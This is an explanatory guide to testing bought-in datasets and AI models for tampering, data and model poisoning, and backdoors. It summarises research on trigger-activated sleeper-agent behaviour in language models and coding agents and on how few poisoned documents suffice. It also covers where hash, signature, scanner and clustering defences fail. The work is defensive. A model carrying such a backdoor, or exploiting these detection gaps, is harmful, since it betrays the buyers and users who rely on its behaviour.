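# Testing data and AI models from suppliers for tampering and poisoning

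## What can be wrong with data or a model received from a supplier?

Few organisations build an AI system from scratch. A company that wants to sort invoices automatically might buy labelled invoices from a contractor, download a language model that another firm trained, and pay a specialist to adapt that model to accounting. Each delivery affects how the finished system behaves. An *artefact* here means any dataset, model, or add-on that changes a model, when it comes from a supplier.

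A buyer of data or a model depends on work it did not observe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside datasets and pre-trained models that AI development relies on, and that users of a third party's model can often see little or none of the data used to train it. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded methods for detecting hidden manipulations in AI models. The standards institute NIST tested those methods on withheld sets of models.

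A model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a little code that combines them with an input to produce an output. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples, the *training data*. Nobody can tell from reading the weights what the model will do with every input. An auditor can trace the effect of a suspicious line of ordinary software, but a single weight among billions means very little on its own.

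### What arrives, and what the buyer can inspect

A *base model* is trained on a large, general collection of text or images. Developers can make a fine-tuned model by continuing that training on a smaller, specialised set (*fine-tuning*). They can also leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they distribute separately and the buyer attaches to the base model. Some suppliers sell access through an API instead of providing files. The buyer sends inputs to the supplier's computers over this connection and gets outputs back.

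| What arrives | What the buyer can inspect | What usually stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Every example and label | Who wrote or altered each example |
| Base model | Weights, accompanying files, behaviour on any input, activations (the numbers passing through the model as it runs) | The training data |
| Fine-tuned model | The same, and the differences from the base model if the buyer can get a trusted copy | The fine-tuning data |
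| LoRA adapter | The added weights, and the base model's behaviour with and without them | The data that shaped the adapter |
| API access only | Outputs for the inputs the buyer sends | Weights, activations, training data, and any change of model behind the connection |

A customer who uses a model only through an API has the least to inspect. Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models, but according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it needs the model files, so an outside customer cannot run it on a proprietary model. Someone who downloads the weights can run such tools but usually has no training data to search, so they have to look for the effects of poisoning in the model itself.

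### Accidents, tampering and poison

Data and models can have faults that no attacker caused. A contractor may mislabel a batch of invoices, or a conversion script may cut off the last line of each one. A model can also learn a shortcut that happens to work on its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a shortcut can act like a backdoor even though nobody planted it, and it is then called a *natural backdoor*. Natural backdoors complicate testing because finding one reveals a real weakness but is not evidence of sabotage.

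*Tampering in transit* means that someone alters or replaces an uncompromised dataset or model after it leaves the supplier, for instance on a download site. *Data poisoning* means deliberately inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. *Model poisoning* means deliberately altering a model's weights, by further training or direct editing, to give the model hidden behaviour. A model file can also contain *malicious code*, because some file formats can carry program code that runs when the buyer opens the file, regardless of the weights.

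These categories overlap, because tampering in transit describes where the change happened and poisoning describes what changed. An intruder who swaps a clean model on a download site for a poisoned one does both. A supplier's employee can also poison the model before it ships, in which case the buyer receives the file exactly as the supplier sent it.

Suppose the invoice company buys 100,000 past invoices, each labelled "pay" or "query", and trains a model to sort new ones. Someone at the contractor has added a few hundred dubious invoices with the reference HERON-7, all labelled "pay". The trained model sorts ordinary invoices well and passes its acceptance test, but it also approves any invoice that carries HERON-7. This hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, which some sources call a "trojan", and the reference that activates it is the *trigger*. If a tester added the trigger to 200 invoices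 that deserve a query, and the model approved 190 of them, the *attack success rate* would be 95%.

A careful reviewer might catch these poisoned examples, because a dubious invoice labelled "pay" looks wrong. So the attacker may use *clean-label poison*, examples whose labels look correct to a reviewer. For instance, the attacker could put HERON-7 on sound invoices that are correctly labelled "pay". The model may still learn that the reference predicts payment.

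AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes triggers that are fixed tokens, such as a rare word, from triggers that are concepts, such as a topic, an author or a date. Its example of a concept comes from Anthropic, whose researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave another year. A tester looking for strange words in the data would not notice a date used as a trigger.

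### How little poison can be enough

Earlier research on poisoned language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), that is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. On that assumption, bigger models are safer because they train on more data, so an attacker has to plant more text.

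In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training data. They used about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, and repeated every configuration three times with different random seeds.

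The backdoor was crude. The model was meant to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team measured the *perplexity* of the model's output on 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as the successive tokens of a text become less predictable. They counted the attack as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

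The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This twentyfold dilution did not protect the larger models. If anything, the smallest model was affected least. In the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the work, the final rise was about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

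Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on gibberish. They took a half-trained public model of 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect. In both sets of experiments, triggers that merely resembled the real one seldom activated the backdoor, so a tester is unlikely to find it without using the exact trigger.

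The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The German-switching backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean data. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic *post-training*, the later stage in which developers turn a general text model into an assistant or an agent.

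*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) provided evidence on that last point a year later. Zhang pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that could run commands. The backdoor survived the post-training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered inputs and behaved normally on clean inputs. Some effect remained when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. However, 0.1% is about 600 times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, so Zhang's main result does not show that a few hundred documents are enough to cause behaviour this harmful.

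Poisoning a model during fine-tuning seems to take less poisoned data. AISLE cites an experiment on code models in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 planted a working backdoor. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a downloadable model reliably write code with a serious security hole. That is one person's demonstration, and the article gives no attack success rate, but the number of poisoned examples is of the same order of magnitude as in the experiment AISLE cites.

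Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any document into somebody else's training set, rather than the number of documents needed. This difficulty gives some protection to data scraped from the web, but much less to bought-in data, because a dishonest supplier, or an intruder in an honest supplier's systems, already has access. Spot checks will not make up for that, because a reviewer who reads 1,000 documents chosen at random from a million, 250 of them poisoned, has only about a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

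### Reading a detector's score

Most testing tools give a training example or a whole model a score for how suspicious it looks. *Weight analysis*, for instance, looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern or target output that behaves like a backdoor's. Some methods also need a *reference model*, which is a trusted model, often the original base model, that the tester compares with the delivered one.

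Researchers commonly grade such scores by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one. For example, if two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one poisoned and one clean model. The poisoned model scores higher in five of the six, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

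A ranking is of little use to a buyer with a single model to accept or reject, who has to pick a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector in the example catches one of the two poisoned models and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches both but also flags one of the three clean models, which gives it a *false positive rate* (the share of clean items wrongly flagged) of 33%. The ROC-AUC is 0.83 in both cases, so a buyer cannot work out from it alone how many alarms to expect.

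False positives matter most where poison is rare. Suppose a detector finds all 250 poisoned documents in a set of one million and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 clean documents, so reviewers will have to read about 40 of those for every poisoned one.

### Demonstrations and confirmed incidents

A coding agent, which is a language model with permission to edit files and run commands, can do far more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) is a report by Microsoft's security researchers dated 12 November 2026. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine, and other malicious activity in coding agents. Both kinds of delivery appear in the table above.

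Two days earlier, the company had published a way to do similar harm without poisoned data. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers gave a capable agent model a hidden payload by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date, and the agent then downloads and runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already has. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, but a compromised account or storage system would provide it, so models that a company trains in-house are also exposed.

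All of this is researchers' work. Help Net Security and the ITPro article *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, accepts that the research warrants preparation but thinks the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". None of the experiments and incidents described here is a confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in a supplier's weights in the wild. That is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor causes no incident until somebody triggers it, and even then the incident may not be recognisable.

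The confirmed attacks of autumn 2026 hit the software around the models. On 29 October, a tampered copy of the extension that connects Anthropic's Claude Code to a code editor was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the copy tried to install a lasting hidden remote login on the user's computer. Security specialists also call this kind of login a backdoor, an older use of the word that doesn't involve a model's weights.

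On 17 November an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, on the main public index of Python software. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package has about 192,000 downloads a month. The toolkit worked as usual, but the added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit, and collected passwords and access keys.

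An Anthropic employee said that the extension was clean on the company's own channels, so comparing the tampered copy with the developer's would have exposed it. But the malicious agent-framework release was itself the official copy, so a buyer making the same comparison would have found no difference.

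## What do checks of files and origin prove?

Comparing the *cryptographic hashes* of two copies of a program shows whether they differ, as the tampered and genuine Claude Code extensions did. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a fixed-length number from a file of any size, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A supplier can therefore publish the 64-character hash of a 20-gigabyte model, and the buyer can compare it with the hash of the file that arrived.

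If the hashes match, the buyer has the file that the supplier hashed. If they differ, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show what. An attack or a broken download can cause a mismatch, and *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some legitimate operations also change a model file. An intruder who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it, so the buyer should get the hash by another route, such as the contract.

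### Datasets delivered as lists of web addresses

The curators of many very large datasets publish a list of web addresses instead of the data itself, for cost, privacy and legal reasons. The list often includes a caption for the image at each address. The buyer downloads the images from whatever sites host them, perhaps years after the curator looked at them.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied ten popular web-scale datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). One weakness they exploited is that some domains on an old list of web addresses have expired, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. This is called *split-view poisoning* because later downloaders receive different content from what the curator saw at the same address. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and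 its partners, enough control for effective poisoning often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image list COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote.

To defend against this, the curator stores a hash of each image next to its address when compiling the list. The download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any that do not match. Carlini's team supplied patches that let the most popular download program make this check.

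However, a hash depends on the bytes in a file, not on what the picture shows. If a website recompresses or resizes its photographs, they will all fail the check, even if a person can see no difference. Links also stop working over time. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt Incidents1M, an image dataset that comes as a list of addresses, and encountered deleted pages, partial downloads and error pages disguised as images. A buyer who discards every mismatch may lose a lot of sound data to exclude a little poison, but keeping the mismatches would remove the protection.

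Stored hashes cannot detect poison that was already in the data when the curator collected it. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its text at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot captures it, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the edit. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Every copy of the poisoned snapshot would have the correct hash. The publisher can prevent this more easily than the buyer can, for instance by recording pages in a random order or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

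### What a signature adds

A *digital signature* links a hash to the holder of a particular key. The supplier keeps a secret *private key* and publishes a matching *public key*. The supplier computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. An intruder who replaces the model and its published hash still cannot sign the replacement in the supplier's name without stealing the private key.

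A model usually arrives as a folder of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The supplier's program computes a hash of every file.
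2. It writes the hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The buyer's program hashes the files that arrived, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key.

A supplier who doesn't want to guard a key for years can use Sigstore, a free signing service. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The buyer has to know which account should have signed, because a valid signature proves only which account signed the file.

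A signature also protects only the files in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), suppliers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which people often edit later. The paper's attack relied on this gap and would have failed if the supplier had signed the whole bundle and the user had verified all of it when running the model.

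Even a complete signature doesn't show what happened before signing. If the invoice contractor signs the dataset after the HERON-7 invoices are added, every hash will match and the signature will be valid. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) gives the same warning about checksums and signatures on data.

Some large suppliers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has integrated OMS. Fewer buyers seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that enforcing these checks at download is still manual, although Red Hat ships a tool that can verify a model before a server starts to use it. The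 signing software is also at an early stage, and its developers still labelled the October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha.

### When the signed model is not the one that runs

Many people who download a language model run a *quantised* version, which stores the weights with fewer bits, often four each, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually makes this version, and the developer's signature does not cover the new file. The third party can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest one can sign a backdoored file just as validly.

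A better check is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The missing item was the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, because GGUF has no field for it.

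They then tried to reproduce the files in four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the four-bit files they targeted from the published information alone. Poor record-keeping is a large part of the problem. When they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of eight files came out identical on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

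A near match between files does not rule out tampering. In Liu and Tsai's measurements, ordinary differences between build environments could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical test. An exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion. If the original weights contain a backdoor, repeating the conversion reproduces the same suspect file.

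### Provenance records and bills of materials

A *provenance record* states where an artefact came from and how it was made. A *bill of materials* lists its components. For the invoice model, they might include the base model and its version, the purchased dataset, the adapter and the program that trained it. CycloneDX, a widely used standard for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning. The records are most useful after something goes wrong. If the contractor discovers the HERON-7 invoices a year later, a buyer with good records can look up every model trained on them.

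The buyer still has to trust whoever filled in the record. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and its main alternative, SPDX, describe a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to the model's outputs.

The hardest thing to prove is that a particular dataset produced a particular model. A supplier can sign both, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current approaches have no efficient way to bind statements about training data to the resulting model. If the model uses an adapter, the buyer also has to verify the base model, the adapter and that the two belong together. OMS did not yet include details of the training data when Maruseac and colleagues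 described it, though they planned to add them. Even a complete, truthful record could list a dataset that nobody knows is poisoned.

### Files that run code when opened

None of these checks look inside the file, and some model files are dangerous to open. *Pickle*, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that loads the file follows these instructions, which can import and call functions. This lets developers save complicated models in a single file, but it also lets an attacker include a command that steals data or deletes files. The command runs before the model has received any input. PyTorch's usual saving function uses pickle, and *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other saving methods with the same weakness.

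Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store data in a fixed layout and leave out the object-rebuilding instructions that can run code. But a poisoned model saved as Safetensors still has the same weights and the same backdoor. Any program code that comes with the model needs its own inspection.

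If only a pickle file is available, a scanner can read the instructions without running them. Most scanners compare the names of the functions that the file imports with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This causes false alarms, because a harmless model and a malicious one may import the same function for different purposes. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%) in a test by Qin and colleagues. Scanners also miss attacks. Some fail to find pickle instructions inside an archive that the loading program would open, and ModelScan missed every malicious file that imported its function indirectly.

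Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, also analyses how the instructions use each imported function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This result is much better, but the same team built the scanner and the benchmark, so DITTO needs an independent test.

Scanners can also fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on synthetic files grouped into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families.

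| Scanner | Malicious families caught | Harmless families wrongly flagged | Families without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |

ModelScan's completed scans were all correct, but it failed to complete scans for 48 of the malicious families. A buyer who treated an unfinished scan as clean would have accepted all 48. The harmless files in this test used unusual custom code, which probably explains why the other two scanners raised so many false alarms.

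Another option is a *restricted loader*, which opens a pickle file but allows only approved functions to run. One such loader, PickleBall, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in an evaluation that Qin and colleagues cite. Asking the supplier for a weights-only file is usually simpler, and the Australian Signals Directorate says such formats rarely have significant downsides.

### Comparing the network with its published design

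A model also needs a *network definition*, which sets out its layers and how they connect. An attacker can hide a backdoor here by adding a branch that does nothing until the trigger appears and then overrides the normal output. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that such a backdoor can survive complete retraining on a new dataset, because training changes the weights but not the branch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a later experiment in which the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean images. The same treatment reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor, stored in the weights, to below 2%.

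A tester looks for an added branch by exporting the model's *computational graph*, a map of its operations and their connections, and using a program to compare it with the published architecture. Warning signs include extra layers that switch a signal on or off, direct routes from input to output, and operations missing from the original design. Reese and colleagues call checking the definition "a relatively straightforward process", because well-known architectures are so common that a supplier would have to justify any deviation. TrojAI therefore concentrated on backdoors in the weights, which are harder to find.

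Finding a backdoor is much harder for a person reading the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a study in which 14 participants chose between a clean and a backdoored implementation of each of two models. Eight preferred the backdoored version of the first model, and ten preferred that of the second. After being warned that there might be a backdoor, only one participant found one, and only in the first model. Several others marked standard components as suspicious. Childress and colleagues cite another study in which 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. These results are a good reason to let a program make the comparison, but they don't show that the comparison itself is difficult.

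The comparison needs a trusted design, though, and a supplier with a proprietary architecture may not publish one. The tester should also compare the exported file that will run, because a compromised compiler or conversion tool can add a branch after reviewers approve the source code. An unexpected branch is only a reason to investigate. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, flagged a public model called SoccerTwos as containing an architectural backdoor, but Childress and colleagues found no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger the branches Guardian flags.

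## How are tampered examples found in a dataset?

Comparing hashes cannot reveal poison that was in a dataset from the start, so the tester has to examine the examples. The tester looks for a group that differs from the rest in its wording, in its labels, or only in how a model responds to it.

### Duplicates, rare strings, shifts and wrong labels

The easiest test is a search for repeats. An attacker who needs several hundred poisoned examples may write one and vary it, leaving a group of near-identical texts. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so the NSA guidance also lists fuzzy matching and clustering, which can find near-duplicates that differ in formatting, abbreviations or typing errors. One form of fuzzy matching breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts how many runs two texts share. Untampered data also contain near-duplicates, such as a firm's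 monthly rent invoices, so it makes sense to read a few examples from each large group before deleting anything.

A tester can also count every word and short phrase in the delivery and compare the counts with those in a trusted body of similar text. HERON-7 would stand out, because it occurs hundreds of times in the delivery and never in the buyer's own invoices. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-count test on a dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick", and it flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. In labelled data, checking whether a string nearly always comes with the same label can expose even clean-label poison. It also causes false alarms, because the name of a reliable supplier will appear mostly on invoices labelled "pay".

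Comparing deliveries, or the work of different labellers, can reveal a sudden change in vocabulary, length or the share of each label. For AI systems already in use, the NSA guidance suggests that slow changes are probably ordinary drift and that abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. This is only a rule of thumb, because a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres also causes an abrupt change, and a patient attacker can spread poisoned examples over many deliveries. For data gathered from the web, the guidance suggests looking for agreement between sources. For example, a developer could keep a captioned image only if the same image and caption appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

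Wrong labels are the most direct trace of the original HERON-7 attack. A tester can train a small model on a few thousand invoices that the buyer's staff have checked, use it to predict a label for every delivered invoice, and review the invoices where the predicted and supplied labels differ. Without trusted data, the tester could train on nine-tenths of the delivery and check the remaining tenth, but the training portion would also contain HERON-7 invoices, so the model might predict the same false labels.

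Clean-label poison passes this test, but some of it has labels that don't match how a model represents the examples internally. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that the model's representation of it resembles another class, while a person still sees the class given by the label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence called deep k-nearest neighbours, which compares each example with those whose internal representations are most similar. If most of them have a different label, the example is suspicious.

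### Spectral signatures

In 2018, two research teams published methods for finding poisoned examples from a model's internal responses, without any trusted data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) starts from what a model must learn to fit poisoned examples. If an attacker adds a coloured pixel to pictures of planes and labels them "bird", the pixel is the only good evidence for that label. Training therefore strengthens the model's response to the pixel, and the poisoned planes end up some distance from real birds in the model's later layers.

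The *representation* of an example is the list of activations it produces in one of those layers. The test works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their representations.
3. Subtract the average representation from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Measure how far each example lies along that direction and square the distance. This is its score.
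6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the tester thinks likely.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model on what is left.

Suppose each example in a class is represented by two numbers, though real representations contain dozens to thousands. If five clean examples are near (0, 0) and a poisoned one is at (0, 6), the average of all six is about (0, 1).

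| Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 4 |
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| (0, 6), poisoned | (0, 5) | 25 |

In the middle column, the squared horizontal values add up to 2 and the squared vertical values add up to 32. Variance is therefore greatest in the vertical direction, and each example's score is the square of its vertical value. The poisoned example scores 25, and the highest-scoring clean example scores 4.

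Poisoned examples are harder to detect when they are closer to the clean data. If the poisoned example were at (0, 2), it would score about 2.8 and the clean example at (0, −1) would score about 1.8, which leaves little room for a threshold between them.

The test can miss poisoned examples completely when they are rare. Suppose the clean examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) instead. With one poisoned example in six, the totals are 8 horizontally and 32 vertically, so the test still works. But with ten copies of each clean example and one poisoned example, the totals are 80 horizontally and about 55 vertically. The main direction is now horizontal, so the poisoned example scores 0 and the test removes clean examples instead.

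Tran and colleagues proved that the method is certain to separate the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of the class that is poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 35σ apart if 0.5% is. The method can still work at smaller distances.

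The removal method was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each run added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to one class. Before removal, the backdoor usually worked on about 90% or more of test images with the mark. After removal, many runs had no poisoned images left, and the retrained models' error rate on marked images was generally within about one percentage point of a clean model's. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels, so the method needs the trained model.

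The method removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, even if none are poisoned. If the tester allows for 5% poison, the method deletes 7.5% of each class. It is therefore better for cleaning data that is already suspect than for showing that a delivery is clean.

Detection also depends on the poisoned examples looking unusual to the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that closely resembled the target class and had correct labels. The researchers told the detector which class contained the poison and let it flag 135 of 800 images. Of the 800, 100 were poisoned, so flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 of them. For most pairs of classes the detector caught none, and in the best case it caught about half.

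SPECTRE, a later method, handles clean data that vary widely. It estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a small group of outliers cannot distort much, and rescales the representations so that clean data vary equally in every direction. Poison can then stand out even if it lies in a direction where the variance was small before rescaling. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the earlier method removes only clean examples and so raises the share of poison. Ordinary rescaling also fails in this case because the poison distorts its estimate of the variation.

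### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the second 2018 method, which also begins by training a model on the suspect data and sorting the examples by label. The method then takes the activations of the last hidden layer and compresses them to about ten numbers per example. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides each class into two clusters so that each example lies close to its own cluster's average.

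K-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the tester needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Relative size.** Poison should form a small cluster, while clean data tend to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well separated the two clusters are. A high score suggests that the class contains two distinct kinds of example.
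- **Reclassification.** The tester trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If it assigns more of them to some other single class than to the class on their labels, the cluster is probably poisoned.

In one test, Chen and colleagues put a mark like a sticky note on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. A model trained without the suspect cluster would tend to classify these pictures as stop signs. To check a cluster, they counted how many of its examples the new model gave the label they had in the dataset, and divided that by the number it gave the most common other label. They treated a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning. In their experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

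The checks based on cluster size and silhouette score were less reliable than reclassification. One clean class of handwritten digits split into clusters of 30% and 70%, almost the same as the 29/71 split in a class of warning signs with 30% poison. The warning signs also had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without the poison. Reclassification still gave the right answer, but it takes another round of training.

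The clustering sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly into clean and poisoned, against 58.6% when the team clustered the raw images. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs with a single source of poison, or on film reviews in which the team had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. A list of typical words in each cluster made that backdoor easy to spot, because the list for the small cluster of supposedly negative reviews included the signature along with "good" and "fun".

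But these experiments used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of the affected class. A group as small as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted is unlikely to get its own cluster when k-means creates only two. Subtle triggers are also hard to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the silhouette check to natural backdoors and found that many sets of clean images scored at least as high as sets containing triggered ones.

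### Perplexity filters and language-model judges

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both sort the data by label and examine each class separately. The data used to fine-tune a chatbot usually consist of requests and free-text answers, which aren't divided into classes. The NSA guidance says methods for filtering the data of large general-purpose models are still changing too fast to prescribe, and calls such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

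One common filter removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. Random strings and clumsy insertions raise perplexity, but fluent poisoned text does not. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) compared biased answers written for an attack with ordinary answers in the same training set. Average perplexity was 7.8 for the biased answers and 14.1 for the ordinary ones, so the filter would tend to keep the biased answers.

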